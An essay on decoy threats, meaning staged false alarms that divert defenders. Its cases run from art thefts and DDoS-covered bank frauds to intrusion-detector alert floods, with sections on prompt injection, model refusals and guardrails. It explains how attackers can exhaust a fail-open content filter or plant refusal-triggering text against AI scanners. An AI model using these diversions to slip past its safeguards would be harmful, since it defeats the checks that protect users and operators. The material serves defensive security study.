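# Decoy threats that divert an AI system's defensive responses from the real attack

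## What counts as a decoy threat, and the terms the cases need

A decoy threat is something an attacker makes look dangerous to trigger a defensive response, such as an alarm, a refusal to answer, an emergency stop or the movement of troops to the wrong place. The real attack is then easier because the defence is busy, switched off or directed elsewhere. Generals and burglars used decoys long before computers existed. Decoys also work against AI systems because many have defences that react automatically, and anyone who learns what triggers these defences can trigger them on purpose. For example, filters block prompts, chatbots decline requests, driverless cars brake for obstacles, and software decides which security alerts need attention.

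The usual teaching example is a burglar alarm. In *Locks and Alarms*, a chapter of the textbook *Security Engineering* (third edition, 2020), the computer scientist Ross Anderson describes an imaginary art thief, Bruno, who sets off a gallery's alarm on a stormy night and hides in the bushes. The guards come out and find nothing. When he sets it off again half an hour later, they don't respond, and he breaks in. To get past the alarm, Bruno only had "to persuade the guards that it has become unreliable", without defeating it technically.

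A similar case occurred at the National Gallery in Athens in January 2012. *'The biggest mistake of my life'* (Stoilas, 2021) recounts the confession that a construction worker made to Greek police nine years later. He said that on a Sunday night he opened an unlocked balcony door, heard a beep and left. Twenty minutes later he tried again, hid in a corridor and heard the lone guard walk by, muttering, which gave him an idea. He opened and closed the door several more times so that the guard would blame a technical fault, and at four in the morning he went in and took a Picasso, a Mondrian and a drawing. *Picasso Works Stolen From Greece's Largest Art Museum* (Boettcher, 2012), citing officials, reported at the time that the repeated alarms led guards to disable at least one alarm. In *Using False Alarms to Disable Security* (2012), the security writer Bruce Schneier recognised a technique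 he had already described in a book.

Besides the false alarms, the thief benefited from a strike that had left the museum short of staff. Some motion sensors still worked, and the guard came running, but by then the thief had spent five to seven minutes taking the pictures out of their frames and was ready to leave.

A much older case comes from Alexander the Great's campaign in India, where King Porus held the far bank of the river Hydaspes with elephants. In *The Anabasis of Alexander*, Arrian describes Alexander leading cavalry up and down the bank at night, raising the battle-cry as if to cross. Porus marched his elephants along the opposite bank to follow the noise. After repeated nights of noise without a crossing, he stopped responding. Plutarch writes in his *Life of Alexander* that Alexander then crossed on a dark and stormy night, some distance from the enemy.

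### A test in four parts

A full diversion needs all of the following:

1. A system responds to perceived threats.
2. Someone supplies the appearance of a threat in order to set that response off.
3. The response costs the defender something, or opens something.
4. The attacker gains by it elsewhere.

The Athens theft counts as a decoy threat. The gallery had an alarm and a guard, the thief manipulated the door to set off the alarm, the staff switched off part of the gallery's protection, and the thief took the paintings.

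The test is more useful for excluding cases. A hurricane can swamp a town's police with thousands of false alarms, as Anderson notes, and looters may take advantage, but it is not a decoy because nobody staged it. The thieves who robbed the Grüne Gewölbe treasury in Dresden in 2019 used arson at a nearby building site to disable an electricity substation, which left the museum without power. The fire helped them, but it was not a decoy either, because it worked by cutting the power and did not need any defence to perceive a threat and respond to it.

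The gain elsewhere is the part most often missing. In *The security of machine learning*, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010) imagine an unscrupulous merchant who wants a competitor's web store to block its own customers as intruders. The merchant profits directly from the blockage, and no second attack slips through behind it, so this is a disabling attack and falls short of a full diversion. Military usage also requires a main operation elsewhere. MITRE's *Key Terms* (2022), a glossary from an American non-profit research organisation, defines a diversion as drawing an adversary's attention and forces away "from the point of the principal operation".

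(The same glossary uses "decoy" for a defender's tool, a fake system that lures intruders away from the real ones. A decoy threat turns this round: the attacker plants the fake, and the defender is the one who falls for it.)

### Three things a response can do to the defender

A decoy can use up the defender's capacity to respond. If alarms go off at many premises at once, the local police run out of cars to send. Anderson calls attacks that saturate the response force "the burglarious equivalent of a nuclear strike". The defence still works, and every officer may be doing the right thing, but there are too few officers to answer every alarm.

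A decoy can also stop the defender from responding. Sometimes people stop because of alert fatigue, the loss of attention that sets in when most alerts turn out to be false. Sometimes they stop because of a rule, as with the many police forces that, after typically three to five false alarms in a year from one site, will not send another car until the alarm company or a keyholder has checked it. The response can also stop by design. In another of Anderson's scenarios, Bruno leaves a smoke grenade on a timer, which sets off the fire alarm, and the burglar alarm is designed to start ignoring its own infrared sensors when that happens.

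A decoy can also draw the defender away, so that the attacker can enter where the defender used to be. In the smoke scenario, even if the infrared sensors go on reporting, the dispatcher is concentrating on getting fire engines to the gallery. Whether a decoy keeps people in place or sends them away depends on the defender's rules. At nuclear reactors, Anderson writes, the discovery of a bomb typically locks the site down with nobody allowed in or out, while a fire sends much of the staff away. He raises this as a puzzle about which rule takes precedence if the bomb goes off.

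The effects can occur in sequence. Alexander's noise first drew Porus along the river, but Porus eventually stopped following it and stayed still, as Alexander needed.

### False positives, false negatives and two kinds of attack

Any detector makes two kinds of mistake. A false positive is a harmless thing that it treats as a threat, and a false negative is a real threat that it lets through. Ordinary evasion aims for false negatives, as when a spammer swaps telltale words for rarer ones so that the filter passes the message. Someone planting a decoy threat aims for a false positive, so that the defence flags something that is harmless, or harmless so far.

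In a full diversion, false positives lead to a later false negative. The guard in Athens learned over the evening to take a beep as a sign of a faulty door, which made a real entry through that door easy to miss. The sensor correctly detected the door opening every time, so a better sensor would not have corrected the guard's misinterpretation.

The defender also cannot solve this problem by adjusting a given detector's sensitivity. Higher sensitivity means fewer missed intruders but more false alarms, and it makes the alarm easier to set off on purpose. Lower sensitivity means fewer false alarms but makes the detector easier to slip past. Anderson calls this trade-off between missed intruders and false alarms pervasive in security engineering.

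Machine-learning research has its own names for the two directions of attack. *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) uses an intrusion detector as its running example, a program that learns to sort network traffic into normal and hostile. An integrity attack works through false negatives, getting hostile traffic classified as normal. An availability attack causes so many false negatives and false positives that the system becomes effectively unusable. The paper also notes that an attacker who can corrupt the detector's training data might use an availability attack to force the administrator to disable the detector, which is roughly what happened to the alarm in Athens. The 2010 paper defines availability attacks more precisely, as attacks that deny service "usually via false positives".

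That later paper also put the contest into a formula, and the formula shows what is special about a diversion. For each input *x*, let *f(x)* be the detector's verdict and *y* the truth. The defender's total loss is then

$$\sum_{(x,y)} C(x, f(x), y),$$

where *C* is the cost of giving that verdict on that input. In an integrity attack the heavy costs sit on the false negatives, and in an availability attack they sit on the false positives. Either way each input has its own price, and the prices add up. Nothing in the sum represents a false alarm at nine in the evening changing what a guard does about a true one at four in the morning. That link is the whole point of a diversion, which one could describe as an availability attack in the service of an integrity attack.

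In 2010, Barreno and colleagues thought availability attacks on a learning component were rare when the attacker had not influenced its training, and suspected that anyone who only wanted to deny service had easier ways to do it. They gave a hypothetical example in which an attacker fakes intrusions that seem to come from a legitimate machine, and the defence cuts that machine off. *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024) describes a concrete version for language models, in which attackers use false positives in a model's safeguards to block legitimate users' requests. These are disabling attacks, because the blocking does not serve a further attack.

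### One stream of text

A language model continues a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To build a product on one, a developer writes instructions ("score this CV against our requirements") and attaches the material the model should work on. The model receives the instructions and the material as a single sequence of tokens.

A candidate can hide a line in the CV telling the model to approve the application, and the model may obey. This is prompt injection, in which a model takes text in the material it reads as an instruction. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, explains why it is so hard to prevent. Databases had a similar weakness, in which text typed into a web form could run as a command. Programmers fixed it by passing the typed text separately, so that the database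 engine could never interpret it as a command. A language model has no such boundary between instructions and data, since "there is only ever 'next token'". Developers can reduce the risk by training a model to give priority to their instructions or by marking outside material as data. David C thinks they may never eliminate it completely, and advises limiting what a fooled model can do.

A decoy threat in text exploits the same single stream, but it only has to resemble material the model must not engage with and doesn't need to contain a command. Malware writers have tried this on AI scanners, hoping the scanner will refuse to read further.

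### Refusals and guardrails

In such a case, either of two different mechanisms may decline the request. In a refusal, the model itself declines. Developers train it to turn down certain requests, and when a text looks like one of those, the model writes an apology instead of an answer. The network that performs the task also decides whether to refuse it, using the same sequence of tokens.

A guardrail sits outside the model and can block its input or cut off its output. *Content filtering*, Microsoft's October 2024 documentation for its Azure OpenAI service, describes a typical one. Separate classifiers check both the prompt and the model's answer for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and grade what they find on four levels from safe to high. The service returns an error message if the prompt is over the limit, and stops the answer short with a label giving the reason if the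 answer is. Microsoft still describes the same basic arrangement in 2026. Engineers call a guardrail a guard model when it is itself a model that sorts text into safe and unsafe.

Whether the filter or the model refused a request matters to whoever has to fix the problem. A customer can loosen a filter's settings, within limits, but has no setting that changes what the model learned in training. It is not always obvious from outside which of the two reacted. Yoshioka (2025), a developer writing on Microsoft's help forum, reported that with every content filter switched off, the name of a Japanese sweet drew "I'm sorry, but I cannot assist with that request" in one spelling and went through in another. This sounds like a refusal by the model, but the service also marked the reply as incomplete, so an outer check may have been involved. The report is one user's account, and Yoshioka was asking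 the forum because they could not tell either.

### When the check gives no answer

Somebody also has to decide in advance what happens if a guardrail breaks down or takes too long. A guardrail that fails open lets things through, like a car-park barrier that rises when the power goes out, while one that fails closed blocks them, like a cash machine that pays out nothing when it can't reach the bank.

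Microsoft's filter failed open, according to its 2024 documentation. If the filter was down or could not finish in time, the request would "still complete without content filtering", and the result would include an error note that programs could check for. This keeps customers' products running, but it also means that an attacker who exhausts such a filter gets unfiltered answers. If a filter fails closed, exhausting it stops answers for everyone. The same overload could therefore be the first half of a diversion against a filter that fails open and only a disabling attack against one that fails closed.

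Better burglar alarms fail closed, meaning that they treat a lost signal as an alarm. The controller in the vault sends the alarm company a continuous coded signal, and if it stops, the company assumes a break-in and sends people out. Anderson's last scenario, which he considers the most powerful attack on alarm systems, exploits this response. Bruno, a thief, cuts the gallery's phone line, hides, and counts the people in uniform who arrive and leave. If the numbers match, the custodian has probably decided to fix the line in the morning. That decision fails open, because it leaves the gallery without a working alarm overnight.

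## Traffic floods and email floods used as cover for theft

A distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack knocks a website offline by sending it more traffic than it can handle. The traffic comes from many computers, usually ones that criminals have infected and control remotely (a botnet), so blocking one sender isn't enough. The site's operators have to separate real customers from junk traffic, call their internet provider, perhaps hire a specialist firm, and explain the outage to everyone else. At a small bank, the people doing this may be the same ones who would otherwise notice a strange login or payment.

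The OCC, a US bank regulator, warned in *Alert 2012-16* (2012) that fraudsters were using traffic floods to distract bank staff while taking over customers' accounts and moving the money out. The OCC added that the floods had also kept customers from reporting suspected fraud and blocked the banks' alerts to customers.

A flood of traffic or email can help a thief by drawing the staff's attention or by jamming the channel used to report the theft. Unlike a beep from a gallery door, a flood does damage of its own, and a jammed channel helps the thief even if nobody at the bank reacts. In that respect it resembles the Dresden fire, which removed a protection without fooling anyone. A flood is a decoy threat only to the extent that it works by drawing the staff's attention, and most published accounts don't separate the two effects.

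### Carphone Warehouse, 2015

Security writers often cite the theft from Carphone Warehouse, a British phone retailer, as an example of a smokescreen. The company discovered the intrusion on 5 August and announced it three days later. According to the first figures, relayed by the pseudonymous blogger Dissent (2015) in *Carphone Warehouse coughs to MEGA data breach*, the intrusion affected up to 2.4 million customers, and encrypted card data of up to 90,000 may have been taken.

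The Telegraph first reported the flood on 11 August, citing unnamed "sources with knowledge of the incident". Dissent (2015) excerpted that report in *Carphone Warehouse hackers ‘used traffic bombardment smokescreen’*. Infosecurity Magazine's *Carphone Warehouse Hackers May Have DDoS-ed Firm* cites only one anonymous person and says the flood came before the theft, "possibly to distract the IT team". Digital Guardian's *DDoS As a Cover for Data Theft*, a later blog post from a security company, presents the smokescreen as fact.

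Graham Cluley's *Did Carphone Warehouse hackers use a DDoS attack as camouflage?* offered a rival explanation from the start, that the hackers' probing and copying of so much data may simply have looked like a traffic flood from inside the company.

In January 2018 Britain's Information Commissioner fined Carphone Warehouse £400,000. *ICO fines Carphone Warehouse £400,000 following systemic data failures* (2018), a summary of the decision by the law firm RPC, describes the attack. Between 21 July and 5 August 2015 an attacker using an IP address in Vietnam scanned the server with a common testing tool, got in through a WordPress installation and uploaded programs for handling the files and databases. Nobody noticed for about 15 days. The company had no firewall for its web applications and no antivirus software on its servers, which all shared a root password known to 30 to 40 employees.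 The number of customers affected had grown to more than three million.

Lambert (2018), in *Information Commissioner fines The Carphone Warehouse £400,000*, counts 11 failings that the commissioner found using evidence that included forensic reports. The theft is well documented, but the claim that a flood served as a decoy rests on anonymous sources, and neither legal summary mentions a flood. That doesn't rule one out, because the commissioner was judging the company's security and didn't need to list everything the attacker did. But an intruder who went unnoticed for two weeks, on servers without antivirus software, had little need for a decoy. The scan also fits Cluley's guess fairly well, since such tools send many requests in quick succession.

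### The bank wire frauds

The American bank cases are better supported. *Fraud Alert* (2012), a joint notice from the FBI, the banks' information-sharing body FS-ISAC and the federal complaints centre IC3, describes thieves who stole bank employees' passwords and wired between $400,000 and $900,000 abroad at a time. In some of the incidents, a traffic flood hit the bank's website before and after the transfers. The alert calls the floods "likely" a distraction. It also notes that in most cases a bank can stop a fraudulent wire only if someone spots it immediately, so even a short flood would be enough.

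According to the same alert, however, most failed transfers failed only because the thieves mistyped the account information. Bank staff were apparently catching very few of these wires, so it is hard to know how much a flood helped the thieves.

KrebsOnSecurity (2013), the reporter Brian Krebs's site, described a theft from Ascent Builders, a construction firm in Sacramento. On the morning of 24 December 2012, the firm's controller tried to check its accounts at Bank of the West. Malware on her computer blocked the page and displayed a message that the bank was offline for 24 hours. The firm phoned the bank, which said everything was fine. Around midday, thieves began moving money out of Ascent's accounts. Not long after sending a batch of transfers, they flooded the bank's real website with traffic and effectively knocked it offline.

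The thieves sent more than $900,000 to 62 "money mules", people recruited to receive stolen funds and pass them on. Ascent learned of the theft only on 26 December, when Krebs called after interviewing one of the mules. The thieves started more transfers that day. By February the bank had recovered about half the money.

The real attack got through, and an unnamed law enforcement official confirmed the flood, but nobody from the bank has said that staff missed the transfers because of it. The bank did not respond to Krebs, and the FBI declined to comment. Malware had kept the customer away from her account before the flood began, and the Christmas Eve timing would have helped the thieves even without a flood.

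Later in 2013 Avivah Litan, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, described a more ambitious version. According to Finextra's *Millions looted as DDoS attacks provide cover for wire transfer heists*, the thieves waited until a flood was under way and then took over the bank's wire application through a privileged user's account. They could then move money from as many customers' accounts as they liked until someone noticed, without breaking into each one. Distraction would matter most in this version, because the thieves could take more money with every minute they went unnoticed. Litan said at least three US banks had suffered such thefts but, as Tom's Guide's *DDoS Attacks Pulling Attention Away from Bank Cyberheists* reports, would not identify them, so outsiders can't check the claim.

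### Was the flood meant to hide the theft?

Surveys have found that nearly half of firms hit by floods also had a breach. Most of these figures come from companies that sell protection against floods, but even figures from a disinterested source would be weak evidence that thieves use floods as cover. If floods struck firms at random, the share of flooded firms that had a breach in a given year would match the share among all firms, even if no thief had planned a flood. The overlap will be larger if big, well-known companies suffer more of both, which seems likely.

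Floods without theft were common in this period. In early 2013, a group calling itself the al-Qassam Cyber Fighters appeared to be behind a second flood against Patelco, a credit union. In CU Times' *Patelco Credit Union Hit Again by DDoS Attackers* (2013), a spokesman said there was no sign of associated fraud, although a regulator had warned credit unions to expect it. Mobile banking kept working throughout.

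Showing that a flood was cover for a theft would take evidence that the same people ran both, and some evidence of their motive. In an early alert quoted by KrebsOnSecurity (2011), the FBI offered an opinion: "The belief is the DDoS is used to deflect attention." It thought the flood was also meant to stop victims from reversing the transfers. Security experts at the time weren't sure, since both the bank and its customer would notice a flood, and a theft without one might have gone undetected for longer.

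The American case against the gang behind GameOver Zeus was a likely source of firmer evidence that thieves used floods as cover. The malware stole banking passwords and, by the FBI's estimate, over $100 million in the US alone. In *Declaration of Special Agent Elliott Peterson*, FBI agent Peterson (2014) explained to a federal court in Pennsylvania how the thefts worked. He provided a ledger of hundreds of fraudulent transfers and identified several types of victim, but his account of the thefts does not include floods as cover. The government was seeking an order to take down the botnet and didn't need to prove that floods were used this way.

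A year later the same agent gave a talk with two security researchers. Their slides, *Gameover Zeus* (Sandee, Werner and Peterson, 2015), give the gang's usual sequence as an international wire, then a DDoS attack on the bank, then cashing out and laundering. One slide reproduces a week-long log of commands to a flooding botnet. The log begins on the evening of 6 November 2012, and its last few commands target a bank's login page. Peterson's declaration also dates the gang's largest known theft, a wire of $6,984,672 from a Florida bank's account, to 6 November. The matching dates suggest a possible connection between the flood and the theft, though the slides black out the target's address and don't link the two events.

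In *GameOver ZeuS*, the paper that went with the talk, Sandee (2015) explains why the attackers might flood a bank's site, or something needed for logging in, after a large fraud. The victim could not then log in and see the missing money. The bank would be hard to reach by phone because many other customers would be calling about the outage, and it would be "in disorder", which might let the transfer slip through. Of these effects, only the disorder at the bank is a diversion in the strict sense. Sandee worked for the security company Fox-IT and had studied the gang's systems closely, so the account is informed, but it is an investigator's explanation, and no published confession or message from the thieves supports it.

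Bruno and the Athens thief used their false alarms to get in. The gang instead begins its flood after the money has left, to distract the bank during the short period in which it could still call the money back.

### Official advice

The simplest advice to banks is to treat a flood as a possible sign of theft. In 2012, the FBI and its partners recommended that banks alert their wire transfer staff as soon as they suspect a DDoS attack, so that staff examine requests more closely. Litan wanted banks to slow down the transfer system during a flood. Either rule makes a flood a poor choice of cover, because it puts the wire desk on alert when the thief wants it distracted.

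However, slowing payments would make an attack worse if the attackers only wanted to disrupt the bank, as the Patelco attackers apparently did, because customers would face delayed transfers as well as a website that is down. Checking large or unusual wires more closely causes less disruption than slowing all payments.

In April 2014 the FFIEC, the council of US financial regulators, issued a joint warning titled *Distributed Denial-of-Service (DDoS) Cyber-Attacks, Risk Mitigation, and Additional Resources*. The OCC passed it on to national banks in *Distributed Denial-of-Service Cyber Attacks, Risk Mitigation, and Additional Resources* (2014). The warning distinguishes politically motivated floods from those that served as a "diversionary tactic" for criminals with stolen passwords, but it cites no cases. The regulators expect banks to assess the risk, monitor traffic to their websites,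 activate a response plan and tell their providers, keep enough staff on for the whole attack, consider sharing information with other banks and the police, and review afterwards what went wrong. The staffing step bears most directly on diversion, because it keeps a flood from occupying the staff who watch for fraud. The FFIEC revised the document in June 2026 to remove references to reputational risk, but kept the warning about diversion.

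### Email floods and the helpful caller

In spring 2024, security companies began reporting a different kind of flood, aimed at one employee's inbox. Hundreds or thousands of emails arrive in a short time, many of them genuine newsletter confirmations that a spam filter is unlikely to block. Then an attacker calls the employee or sends a Microsoft Teams message, claiming to be from the company's IT support and offering to fix the problem. The employee grants remote access, and the attacker uses it to install malware.

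The security company Rapid7 described this method in May 2024 and linked it to Black Basta, a ransomware gang that locks victims' files and demands payment. None of the cases Rapid7 had handled reached the ransomware stage. Microsoft reported the same method that month from a group it calls Storm-1811, and said that some of those intrusions ended with Black Basta's ransomware. In January 2025 another security company, Sophos, reported more than 15 incidents over three months, with as many as 3,000 messages reaching a victim in under an hour. All three companies sell security products, but they were describing intrusions they had investigated, which is better evidence than a survey. MITRE has since added "Email Bombing" to ATT&CK, its public catalogue of attackers' techniques.

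An email flood can serve as a smokescreen by burying a bank's fraud warning under junk. The bank thief needs a separate way in, such as a stolen password, and hopes that the defenders are too busy to look at the wire transfers. An attacker who floods a mailbox and poses as IT support instead gets in through the employee's defensive response. The employee is right to get help from IT when the mailbox becomes unusable, but the attacker has arranged to be the one who answers.

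Intent is also much easier to establish here, because the caller cites the flood as the reason for the call. In the bank cases, investigators had to infer from timing that the flood and the theft were connected.

Employees caught in an email flood should check who is offering to help them. Teaching them to recognise the flood won't help much, because they already recognise it and want help for that reason. An employee who gets a call offering help can hang up and call the IT department on its usual number. Microsoft also advised companies to block or remove Quick Assist, the remote-help program built into Windows, where they don't use it. KrebsOnSecurity gave bank customers similar advice about calls in 2013. It said that if a page claims the bank's site is down and offers a phone number, customers should ignore that number and call the one on their bank card.

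## False alarms aimed at intrusion detectors and alert queues

Watching for attacks was at most part of the job for the employees in the flood cases. Many organisations also run a security operations centre (SOC), whose staff spend nearly all their time on it. Their intrusion detectors raise an alert when network activity looks like an attack. Analysts then triage the alerts, closing some and investigating others. An attacker who can trigger the detectors at will can use up the analysts' time without knocking anything offline.

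### Early work on provoked alarms

Ptacek and Newsham (1998), in *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service*, expected a smart intruder to attack the intrusion detector first, either to disable it or to make it report false information, "distracting security personnel from the actual attack in progress". They tested four of the most popular commercial detectors and found weaknesses in all of them.

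These detectors monitored copies of the network's traffic but did not control the traffic itself. Such a detector fails open, meaning that if it crashes or falls behind, traffic keeps flowing unmonitored. It is also easier to exhaust than the machines it protects, because each machine handles only its own traffic while the detector has to follow all of it. It can run out of processing time, memory, disk space for logs or network capacity.

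Even innocent-looking traffic can fill a detector's memory, so an attacker can exhaust it without a decoy. But some detectors also reacted to what they found, for example by having a router block the address an attack seemed to come from. Ptacek and Newsham described two problems with these reactions that do depend on a false appearance of threat. First, a router can store only so many blocking rules, so reactions to fake attacks can leave no room for a rule against a real one. Second, senders can forge their address on some kinds of traffic, so an attacker can get a detector to cut its own network off from machines it needs. Barreno and colleagues gave much the same example of this second problem, a disabling attack, 12 years later.

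Ptacek and Newsham concluded that some types of attack may never justify an automatic reaction, because anyone can fake them using a forged address. Their tests recorded whether a detector reported a known attack on a web server. They also warned that staff could be distracted, but they inferred this from how the systems worked rather than from the tests.

Three years later, Patton, Yurcik and Doss (2001), in *An Achilles’ Heel in Signature-Based IDS*, showed how easily an outsider could produce false alarms. They used Snort, a free detector that compares traffic with a list of signatures, which are patterns typical of known attacks. Harmless traffic that contains one of these patterns sets off the same alarm as the attack. They triggered alarms for almost every signature they tried, several hundred in all.

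According to the paper, attackers can use such alarms to cover a real attack, to blame someone else by forging the sender, or, with enough of them, to discredit the detector's records as evidence. Patton and colleagues call the use closest to the Athens theft "target conditioning." The attacker repeats some activity until the administrator investigates, finds nothing and marks it as a false positive, then uses the same activity to break in. If the administrator has set up a filter, the defender is worse off than the gallery was before its staff disabled the alarm. The guard in Athens heard each beep and could have changed his mind, but no one sees a filtered alert.

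Patton and colleagues set off alarms but did not test a full diversion, because their experiment had no staff to mislead and no second attack to hide. They found it hard to say whether anyone was exploiting the weakness yet. They knew of at least three other projects that had built similar tools, after which the FBI and another US agency had issued warnings.

The intrusion detector Snort judged each packet, a small unit of network traffic, separately. The main remedy was to have the detector also keep track of which connections had been properly opened, so it could discard many fake packets that didn't belong to one. This check is harder for traffic that never opens a connection.

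### One false alarm in 100,000

Even if nobody triggers false alarms on purpose, most of a very accurate detector's alarms can be false when attacks are rare. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) gives the example of a small site with a few dozen users that generates a million log records a day. The site suffers two attempted intrusions a day, and each leaves traces in ten records, so only 20 of the million records are malicious.

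Write *I* for a malicious record and *A* for an alarm. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that an alarm is real is

$$P(I\mid A)=\frac{P(I)\,P(A\mid I)}{P(I)\,P(A\mid I)+P(\neg I)\,P(A\mid \neg I)}.$$

Suppose the detector catches every malicious record and raises a false alarm on only 1 harmless record in 100,000. Then

$$P(I\mid A)=\frac{0.00002\times 1}{0.00002\times 1+0.99998\times 0.00001}\approx 0.67.$$

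Every 100,000 records produce two real alarms and one false one, so a third of the alarms are false even though the detector is close to perfect. If it catches only 70% of malicious records, the share of real alarms drops to about 58%. The false-alarm rate matters far more. If it rises to 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of alarms are real, even with perfect detection.

Axelsson assumed that the site's one security officer could tolerate half of all alarms being false, and thought even this was optimistic. Studies of people running power stations, paper mills and large ships suggested that most operators would stop trusting a device with that many false alarms. Nobody had done such experiments with intrusion detection. Axelsson also repeated advice to burglars, dating back to at least 1948, to tackle an alarm system during working hours, when the staff are used to false alarms.

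Lowering a detector's false-alarm rate doesn't protect it against decoy threats, because that rate describes how the detector handles ordinary traffic. If engineers spend years reducing false alarms from 1 in 1,000 records to 1 in 100,000, an attacker can bring the share of real alarms back down to 2 in 100 by adding 97 decoys to every 100,000 records.

### A queue with more alerts than time

Suppose 1,000 alerts arrive in a day, the team has time to check 100, and nobody can tell a real alert from a false one without checking it. On average, the team will check a tenth of the real alerts, however accurately it judges the ones it opens. If an attacker adds 1,000 decoys, that share falls to a twentieth.

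This overstates the danger somewhat, because an intrusion often sets off more than one alert. If the team checks a share *c* of the queue at random, the chance that it opens at least one of an intrusion's *k* alerts is roughly

$$1-(1-c)^k.$$

With *c* at a tenth and ten alerts from the same intrusion, the chance that the analyst examines at least one of them is about 65%. The extra 1,000 decoys reduce it to about 40%. The analyst still has to recognise that the alert comes from a real attack.

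The calculation also depends on the alerts being indistinguishable, which they rarely are. If 900 of the 1,000 clearly share a cause, an analyst can check a few, close the rest together and have time for the other 100. Sorting and grouping are therefore a good defence against crude floods. But target conditioning exploits this shortcut, because the attacker wants the alert for the real attack to fall into the group that analysts close without looking.

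### Huang and Zhu's model of limited attention

Huang and Zhu (2021), in *Combating Informational Denial-of-Service (IDoS) Attacks*, drop the assumption made so far that an analyst who opens an alert always judges it correctly. They describe informational denial of service, in which a flood of alerts uses up a person's attention much as a flood of traffic uses up a server's capacity. The attacker creates the flood with feints, attacks launched only to raise alerts, and hides real attacks among them.

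In the model, feints and real attacks arrive at irregular intervals, and each raises an alert. The alert has a label, such as the part of the system under attack, but the label doesn't show whether the attack is real. An operator can inspect only one alert at a time and has to classify it as a feint, a real attack or unknown. The operator needs a certain amount of uninterrupted time to decide correctly. If another alert arrives before then, the operator turns to it and leaves the previous one unresolved.

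The remedy is to interrupt the operator less often. Software highlights every *m*-th alert and makes the others inconspicuous, for instance by muting their sound. The operator can then work on one alert until the next highlighted one appears. Nobody inspects the alerts in between, and the system records them as unknown.

In the worked case, alerts arrive at random at an average rate β, and a proper inspection takes a time τ. The chance that the operator has enough time is

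$$e^{-\beta\tau}\sum_{n=0}^{m-1}\frac{(\beta\tau)^n}{n!}.$$

If nothing is held back, *m* is 1 and the chance is just $e^{-\beta\tau}$, which shrinks quickly as alerts speed up. Suppose that two new alerts arrive, on average, in the time one inspection takes, so that βτ is 2. The formula then gives the following:

| Alerts highlighted | Chance of enough time for a highlighted alert | Share of all alerts that get enough time |
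|---|---|---|
| Every one | 14% | 14% |
| Every 2nd | 41% | 20% |
| Every 3rd | 68% | 23% |
| Every 4th | 86% | 21% |
| Every 5th | 95% | 19% |

In this example, coverage is highest when the operator ignores two out of every three alerts, because an operator who tries to inspect every alert has time to finish very few. Even then, coverage is only 23%, so most real attacks don't get a proper inspection under any schedule.

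Huang and Zhu tested the idea in numerical simulations in which 60% of attacks were feints. Given enough time, their simulated operator recognised every feint and 90% of the real attacks. As the software held back more alerts, the error rate on the highlighted ones fell to 4%. The overall effect on the defender depended on the penalty for skipping an alert. When that penalty was about equal to the reward for a correct decision, total risk fell as *m* rose to around four, then climbed again. When the penalty was much larger, each alert held back increased the risk, and the operator did best to glance at as many as possible.

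The model isn't based on human data. Huang and Zhu assumed how accuracy depends on time, and they assigned the same penalty to every skipped alert, whether it was a feint or a real attack. The second assumption is hard to accept in a diversion, where the attacker wants the defender to skip the real attack. A defender who doesn't know what the flood of alerts is hiding can't say how large the penalty should be, and the model's advice depends on it.

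Highlighting every third alert also ignores what the alerts are about. In *RADAMS* (2021), Huang and Zhu had the software choose which alerts to play down based on their labels and learn from the results of the operator's inspections. The simulated operators were more realistic, with levels of expertise and stress. The adaptive version reduced risk by up to 20% compared with the default of playing down no alerts. This is a modest gain for a defence tested in the same model it was fitted to, and the operators were again all simulated.

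### Alert fatigue in working security centres

The usual real-world example is the 2013 theft of customers' card data from the American retailer Target. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, recount that Target had installed a $1.6 million detection system months earlier. The system detected the thieves' malware, and the company's SOC in Bangalore passed the alarm on to Minneapolis, where nobody acted on it. The system could also have deleted the malware automatically, but Target's security staff had switched that function off. Alahmadi and colleagues say this is common, because most SOCs distrust their detectors too much to let them interrupt the business. No decoy was involved, but ordinary false alarms may have been enough to make the staff sceptical.

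For "99% False Positives", Alahmadi and colleagues surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21, from seven security operations centers. In the survey, 14 of the 20 agreed that their tools frequently produce false positives and 2 disagreed, while 12 found the number of alerts overwhelming and 4 did not. The researchers recruited this small sample through their contacts. Despite its title, the study did not measure how many alarms are false.

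When the interviewed analysts complained about false positives, they mostly meant what the study calls benign triggers. In these cases the detector had correctly found what it was built to find, such as outdated software, but the organisation knew about it and had a reason to keep it. A more accurate detector wouldn't remove these alarms, because deciding that one is harmless takes knowledge of the organisation.

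In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (2024), Yang, Chen and colleagues studied 115 million real network alerts from 2018 to 2022. The alerts came from the nine-person security operations centre at the NCSA, an American supercomputing centre, which received between 24,000 and 134,000 a day. Only 0.01% of the alerts were related to successful attacks, while at least 27% came from failed attacks and 49% were benign triggers.

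At the low end of that range, nine people spending two minutes on each alert would get through 2,160 in an eight-hour day, or 9% of the queue. Since 2020 a router at the centre has handled some alerts automatically, for instance by blocking the address concerned. Ptacek and Newsham warned about this kind of reaction. Its safety depends on whether the alerts that trigger it could come from a forged address.

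The logs also include an intrusion from November 2021 in which an attacker got into a server through a badly configured database, then set off more than a thousand alerts by using it to probe other machines. Nearly all of the alerts came after the server was compromised. Four of the 11 successful attacks in the period could not be detected from the network alerts, so even an analyst with unlimited time to read the queue would have missed them.

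The failed attempts make deliberate floods difficult to identify, because a feint looks the same in the logs as a genuine attack that failed. With over a quarter of the queue already made up of failed attempts, investigators would have trouble proving afterwards that an attacker had planted decoys among them. It was similarly unclear whether the bank floods were meant as decoys.

Vendors' figures make alert fatigue look even worse. *As AI adoption grows, more security alerts are ignored* (Davison, 2026) reports a survey of 250 professionals for Prophet Security, which sells AI for investigating alerts. Respondents said their organisations leave 28% of alerts uninvestigated on average, and 60% said an uninvestigated alert had later turned into a serious incident. Most relevant to decoys, 40% said their organisation had disabled detection rules, or considered it, because it couldn't keep up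 with the alerts. A patient attacker would want rules disabled, but the figure doesn't separate organisations that disabled them from those that only considered it.

To measure how much an analyst's accuracy drops as alerts pile up, researchers would have to give analysts queues of different lengths and compare their decisions, because interviews, logs and surveys can't show the size of the drop.

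### When an AI does the triage

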